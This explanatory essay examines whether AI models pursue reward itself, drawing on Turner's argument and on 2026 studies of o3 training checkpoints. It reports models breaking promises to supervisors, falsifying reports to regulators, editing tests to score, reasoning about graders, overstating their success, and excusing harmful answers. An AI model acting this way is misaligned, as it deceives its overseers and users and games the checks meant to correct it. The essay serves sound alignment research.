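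A utility function fitted to one kind of choice does not reliably predict other kinds. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to standard preference questions with their choices in strategic games. The answers implied more concern for the other player's payoff and for the environment than the choices did, so a utility function fitted to the answers would have predicted more generous play.

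Small changes of context also affect models' choices. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models chose between ordinary and premium products. On average, they picked the premium one more than twice as often when the prompt contained a cue associated with pleasure as when it contained one associated with practicality. A single utility function could arguably cover both cases if a special treat counts as a different outcome from a routine purchase. Paying with a gift card instead of a bank account raised the rate by 36%, and it is harder to argue that this changes the outcome. People respond to such cues too, but anyone predicting a model's choice would need to know the cue as well as the products.

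All this evidence comes from behaviour, and a model might give consistent answers without evaluating anything, so some studies have examined models' activations. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict an outcome's fitted utility from a model's activations. In larger models, the probes predicted the choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* used similar probes on two open models and found a direction in their activations that tracks which tasks they prefer, even as the prompt changes those preferences.

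According to a summary from MATS, a research training programme, a probe trained on a model's ordinary helpful assistant character also predicts and steers the choices of very different characters, including an evil one with roughly opposite preferences. So the network seems to represent how much the current character likes something in the same way across characters. This is some support for the mechanistic claim, because the representation influences choices and doesn't just summarise them, but it doesn't show that the model predicts the consequences of its actions.

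A fitted utility function describes only the character that was answering, and a user can change the character with a few lines of text. A function fitted to the helpful assistant would predict the evil character's choices less accurately than random guessing.

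## Whether OpenAI's o3 came to pursue its reward in training

Researchers have fitted utility functions to language models' answers about pets, money and lives, which trainers are unlikely to have scored directly. Heavy training by reward might also make a model prefer the reward itself. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that this was unlikely. In 2026, experiments on partly trained versions of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, suggested that training had produced something close to such a preference.

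### Turner's argument

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, defines a reward optimiser by its choices, such as reliably taking reward without pizza over pizza without reward. Turner claims that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake, and that reward is not best understood as a utility function.

Both claims rest on how reward changes the agent in training. Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is presumably processing rubbish, bins and arm movements at the time, so reward strengthens those computations. If the robot later learns that the button causes the updates, it still has no reason to press it, because reward strengthened no computations about the button, and pressing it would only make the robot more likely to press it again.

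Turner argues that although training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, it selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. (The CoinRun agent, which learned to run right, fits this well.) Turner adds that evolution selected for passing on genes, but people did not end up with that aim.

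An agent with some other goal may even have a reason to avoid the button. If the robot wants rubbish put away and can foresee that pressing the button would make it care about the button instead, it can expect that pressing it would leave more rubbish lying around.

Turner sees a reward function as a schedule of reinforcement, which he thinks trainers should judge by the agent it produces. Designers already treat it this way when they add small rewards for steps towards a goal, since they don't value those steps for their own sake.

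### The case for expecting reward-seekers

In the comments on the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that a system that understands its situation well will tend to get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour the former. For example, a coding agent might face 100 tasks, five of which have faulty automatic tests that reject the correct solution. An agent that always writes the correct solution passes 95, while one that works out what the tests accept passes all 100. Pursuing reward therefore has an advantage over pursuing something that usually goes along with it if the two ever differ in training.

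Another researcher, Steve Byrnes, replied that the agent might never find this out. It could come to want task completion early on, then avoid experiences that would change what it wants, much as people avoid addictive drugs. Lukas Finnveden thought this less plausible where reward and task constantly differ in small ways. For example, a model that learns from human ratings can almost always get slightly more reward by considering what the rater will like.

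Another objection is that some systems plan using predicted reward, and so do aim for reward. Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximise expected reward, but doubts that training produces anything like it. Leela is a more practical case. Its training rewards game results, and its engineers made reward the target by building a search around a predictor of those results.

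In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free methods that adjust a policy directly. That excludes Leela, but the question remains open for model-free methods because the Sokoban network learned to plan under model-free training, and a more capable network could in principle learn to plan for reward.

The essay also set language models aside. In a later essay, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner withdraws one of the original arguments, that an agent forms its main goals early in training, before it knows anything about reward. But a language model has already read about reward when this training starts, so it can think about reward from the beginning, and training can strengthen those thoughts. Turner now considers the direct pursuit of reward more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce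 it spontaneously.

Turner also separates the pursuit of reward from specification gaming, in which a system finds an unintended solution, such as writing the tests' expected answers directly into a program. Language models often do this but seldom interfere with the reward itself. When Anthropic led its model Claude by stages towards rewriting its own reward function, it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. A commenter on the essay placed o3 between the two. In the commenter's view, o3 seemed to want to "solve the task", by a standard closer to the reward than to what people intended, but probably wouldn't short-circuit the reward if it could.

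### Why good behaviour can't settle it

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how far o3 sought reward. The study was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. The researchers count a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a set of automatic tests, another model or a monitor that watches the model in use.

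Suppose trainers want honest reports and the grader rewards honest reports. A model that aims to do what the trainers want will write them, and so will a model that aims for a high score. Both get the same reward, so training cannot favour one over the other.

With CoinRun, trainers could fix a similar problem by moving the coin in some training levels. That doesn't work here, because the grader has to reward something in any new situation the trainers add, and a reward-seeker that correctly guesses what that is will do it. If the grader rewards something the trainers didn't want, training favours the reward-seeker.

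A model's written reasoning can help show whether it is pursuing reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the team's shorter account of the study, shows a late version of o3 responding to a request for a random odd number. The prompt also contained what looked like a stray block of data, which revealed that the grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. But the researchers picked this example for its clarity, and a model can act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down.

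Researchers can also tell the model what the grader wants and watch what it does, but a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. In one case GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. An observer can't tell whether such a model cares about users or about passing the test.

### Changing what a model believes

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs through further training. They had a language model write thousands of articles, memos and transcripts set in a fictional world where some claim is true. They then trained the model under study to predict this text, so that it would learn the claim much as it had learned facts from its original training text. In one document, OpenAI's chief executive insists that double quotation marks in computer code reflect the company's values. The documents described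 what people and graders prefer but never how AI models behave, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

Giving a model one new belief about what its grader likes isn't enough to distinguish reward-seeking from other motives. If the model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style, it may infer that users like the style too, and adopt it for their sake. The researchers saw this kind of inference in early tests with a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. When they gave it documents in which European law required a particular style, it concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style.

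To prevent this, they set two parties against each other and fine-tuned two copies of each model. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers a style f and the other party prefers the alternative. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

gap = (rate of f in the first copy) − (rate of f in the second copy)

If the first copy uses f in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that favoured the other party would have a negative gap. A model with its own preference for f would use it about equally often in both copies, so its gap would be near zero.

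The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. The alternatives to the grader were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European regulation that the model had little reason to follow.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or the leadership. The method identified the right party for all three versions on short programming tasks. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on average. The researchers attribute the failure to that version's training, not the method. This is plausible because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the extra training moved it towards users. Even so, the check is most convincing for short tasks.

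### What happened to o3

OpenAI had saved versions of o3, called checkpoints, during a reinforcement learning run that aimed only to improve its abilities. None had received safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues took four checkpoints, from early to late in the run. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each, one for every combination of three coding styles, six pairs of parties and two directions, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

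On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew over the run against all three rivals. The gap between two of the other parties changed comparatively little when the documents set them against each other, so later checkpoints had probably not just become better at absorbing documents or more obedient to whoever the documents described. The growth was clear on some sets of tasks, including the short ones, and mixed on others.

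The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In the main test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but needs the tool to finish its coding task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty. The other set reversed the two. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts in which the model broke its promise:

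| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

At the early checkpoint, the belief that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the odds that the model would break a promise. At the late checkpoint, it multiplied those odds by about 68.

When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early checkpoint did, even though the documents described a leadership that preferred a finished task. The late checkpoint was therefore not simply less honest than the early one. In both conditions, it mostly sided with the grader against the leadership.

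Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so most of the difference comes from the documents in which the grader rewards honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below where it started. The researchers suspect that reading so much text about honesty made the model think about honesty more, regardless of who the documents said wanted it. They found the same contrast between the two checkpoints in a second test, in which the model faces penalties unless it falsifies a report to regulators.

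In one attempt, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership would treat a broken commitment as a failure. It then predicted that the grader would run the tests and fail it if it gave up, and decided to make the promise and break it. Taken at face value, this reasoning shows the model predicting outcomes and then choosing between them. But the researchers selected this example too, and they caution that a model's written reasoning often doesn't match what it does.

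They also studied two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks where a model could score by editing the tests, which both had learned to do. They measured how far each model followed the grader in a choice between two ways of building a list in code, and averaged the gap over the three rivals. Training to exploit the tests had raised the average gap from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model. The documents never mentioned editing tests, and building a list has nothing to do with editing them, so gpt-oss-120b had apparently learned something more general than how to edit tests for reward.

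### A comparison with devaluation

The experiment resembles a devaluation test because it changes the model's beliefs without letting it learn from new rewards for its actions. The model's behaviour followed the new belief, as a goal-directed description predicts. If late o3 had broken promises purely out of habit, because doing so had earned reward in the past, both copies should have broken them about equally often.

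A devaluation test makes the outcome worthless, whereas these documents changed which action would bring it about. The equivalent for rats would be to let them discover, without pressing either lever, that pellets now come from the other one. Rats that switched levers would be acting on a prediction about pellets. But the experimenter would still need to spoil the pellets to find out whether the rats would stop pressing once pellets were worth nothing to them.

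One could devalue the grader's approval by writing documents about a grader whose scores nobody uses. Apollo's *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026) similarly suggests changing a model's beliefs about whether its graders have any power over its long-term goals. A model that seeks approval only as a means, for instance to stop its developers from modifying it, should lose interest in a grader it believes has no power. A model that values approval for its own sake should keep seeking it.

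A model with an ingrained habit of working out what graders want and doing it should behave the same way in the proposed test as a model that values approval for its own sake. The test would therefore identify a model that seeks approval as a means to something else, but would not by itself distinguish the other two. The existing results fit all three explanations. Apollo suggests in its list of problems that today's models mostly try to please graders without an ulterior motive, but this is a judgement, and the study did not measure it.

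The model may be pursuing something other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a model might instead want training to reinforce each of its individual actions, or want developers to deploy it. It considers such motives about as plausible as wanting reward, and in training they would often lead to the same behaviour as wanting reward. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* answers "we can't tell what it is" to the common reaction that late o3 just wants a high reward on the task in front of it.

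### How far the result reaches

Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of task. They looked mostly at short coding tasks, where training by reward is intense and the prompt often shows what the tests check. A model that seeks reward in these tasks might behave quite differently in ordinary conversation. The evidence that reward-seeking increases during training comes from a single run of one model.

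Fine-tuning on millions of words could change more than the intended belief. The researchers could have checked for this by comparing the fine-tuned copies with the originals on a broad range of unrelated prompts, but they did not. They also can't rule out that the documents about the grader were more persuasive than those about its rivals. That would inflate the gap at every checkpoint, but it doesn't easily explain why the same documents had more effect on later checkpoints.

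The study's main limitation as a test of expected utility theory is that it involved no gambles. Each copy learned that the grader had a definite preference, so the results can show whose preference a model follows, but not how it weighs one probability of reward against another.

The same method could be extended to do so. Suppose the documents describe a grader that gives 1 for a finished task and 0 for an honest failure, but detects a broken promise with probability p and then gives −2. If the model can finish the task only by breaking a promise, doing so has an expected reward of (1 − p) − 2p, or 1 − 3p. A model that maximised expected reward would break its promise whenever p was below a third. A model that did so only when p was below a fifth would be averse to risk, and one that ignored p would not be maximising expected reward. Estimating a full utility function would require observing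 many such choices.

### Other evidence about graders

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had reported in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that o3 thought more about its graders as this training went on. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" for reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the situation the prompt describes. Metagaming became more common in tests of both ability and alignment. In the alignment tests, the share of attempts in which o3 remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included no tasks of that kind. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, since metagaming also rose in a test where o3's reasoning stayed roughly the same length.

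o3 didn't always behave worse when it thought more about graders. In one test, it considered a growing range of ideas about what might be rewarded, but misbehaved about as often at the end of the run as at the start. This is one reason to measure how a model's behaviour responds to its beliefs about the grader, instead of counting how often it mentions the grader.

Safety training reduced metagaming much more in one test than in another. In the test about falsifying reports, metagaming fell from 54.9% of attempts at the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the large drop meant that o3 had acquired better motives or had stopped writing its reasoning down. The contrastive measurement might help to answer this,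 but nobody has published it for the released o3.

Højmark and colleagues cite evidence from inside newer models, reported in two of Anthropic's system cards, which it publishes alongside its models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the network's activations detected signs of awareness of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, including ones where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When researchers pushed Claude Fable 5's activations away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward in training fell. So the representation was helping the model to earn reward, as one would expect from Christiano's argument. Turner's robot had no such representation, since it processed only rubbish and bins.

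In *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, nostalgebraist (2026) draws a different lesson from everyday use, separating "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". This is close to the distinction between habit and goal-directed control. Claude Opus, for instance, tends to make its work look more successful than it is. It will readily agree that a user dislikes this and then keep doing it, much like the rats that went on pressing for pellets they no longer wanted to eat.

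Schoen replied that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants, and cited the contrastive study. nostalgebraist had already accepted this, and answered that the essay was about how much the behaviour depends on context. The two positions are compatible if models pursue reward flexibly in tasks that resemble their training, but only carry over habits from training to other tasks.

The example of Claude Opus doesn't clearly show a habit, either. A user's displeasure devalues the behaviour only for a model that is trying to please the user. If Claude believed that graders like confident reports, it might keep writing them for a user who dislikes them. Comparing two copies of Claude with opposite beliefs about whether graders like confident reports would help to show whether it writes them out of habit or to please graders.

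Another study shows reward working much as Turner described. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) first trained a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a written set of rules, one of which was to avoid harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as mathematics problems. The original model, which had not been trained on the rules, gave harmful answers to 8% of such requests before the reward training and 82% after 60 steps of it. The models trained on the rules had reached 60% after 60 steps, but had nearly caught up after 120.

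In 92% of their harmful answers, the models with rules argued that the rules didn't apply, for example because the weapon in question was small. The original model argued this way in only 34% of its harmful answers. Reward had apparently strengthened whatever reasoning led to the rewarded answer, which for a model with rules against harm was usually an excuse. Khursheed and colleagues did not vary the models' beliefs about the grader, so the excuses could partly reflect reward-seeking, but the result can be explained without it.

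### What is left of Turner's claims

Turner's account of what reward does holds up well. Reward strengthens the computations that lead to it, and nothing in the definition of reinforcement learning makes the trained agent value reward. The evidence weighs more against the forecast Turner drew from this account. Late in training, o3 often did what it believed the grader rewarded when it believed its developers wanted something else, and it did so more than it had earlier in training.

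The change fits Turner's mechanism if the model knows about graders in advance. Turner mentions one way it could happen in his 2022 essay. If an agent trains on many kinds of task, thoughts about reward can help with all of them, while thoughts about mazes help only with mazes. This looks like a good description of what happened with o3, though Turner considered it only one possibility, because training on many tasks also favours agents that simply do what is rewarded.

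The results still don't show that o3 is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, which would be a model that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. In one condition of the test with the promise, finishing the task earned reward, so o3 didn't have to choose between them. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and late o3 usually gave up the task. This is closer to the choice Turner describes, but o3 could also have given up the task in order to be honest. The tests of coding style didn't force a choice between the task and reward either, because the model could complete the task in either style. The request for an odd number did so more clearly, and o3 gave up the task for the reward, but that is a single selected example.

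Turner's other claim, that reward is not a utility function, still holds. o3 followed the graders described in the documents even though they were fictional, so its behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader and not on the reward function in OpenAI's code. An observer who saw only the copy that believed in an honest grader would conclude that late o3 values keeping its word, while one who saw only the other copy would conclude that it values finished work above honesty. No fixed utility function over promises and finished tasks predicts the behaviour of both copies. A utility function that gives weight to the grader's approval predicts it fairly well, but only for an observer who also knows what each copy believes the grader approves of.
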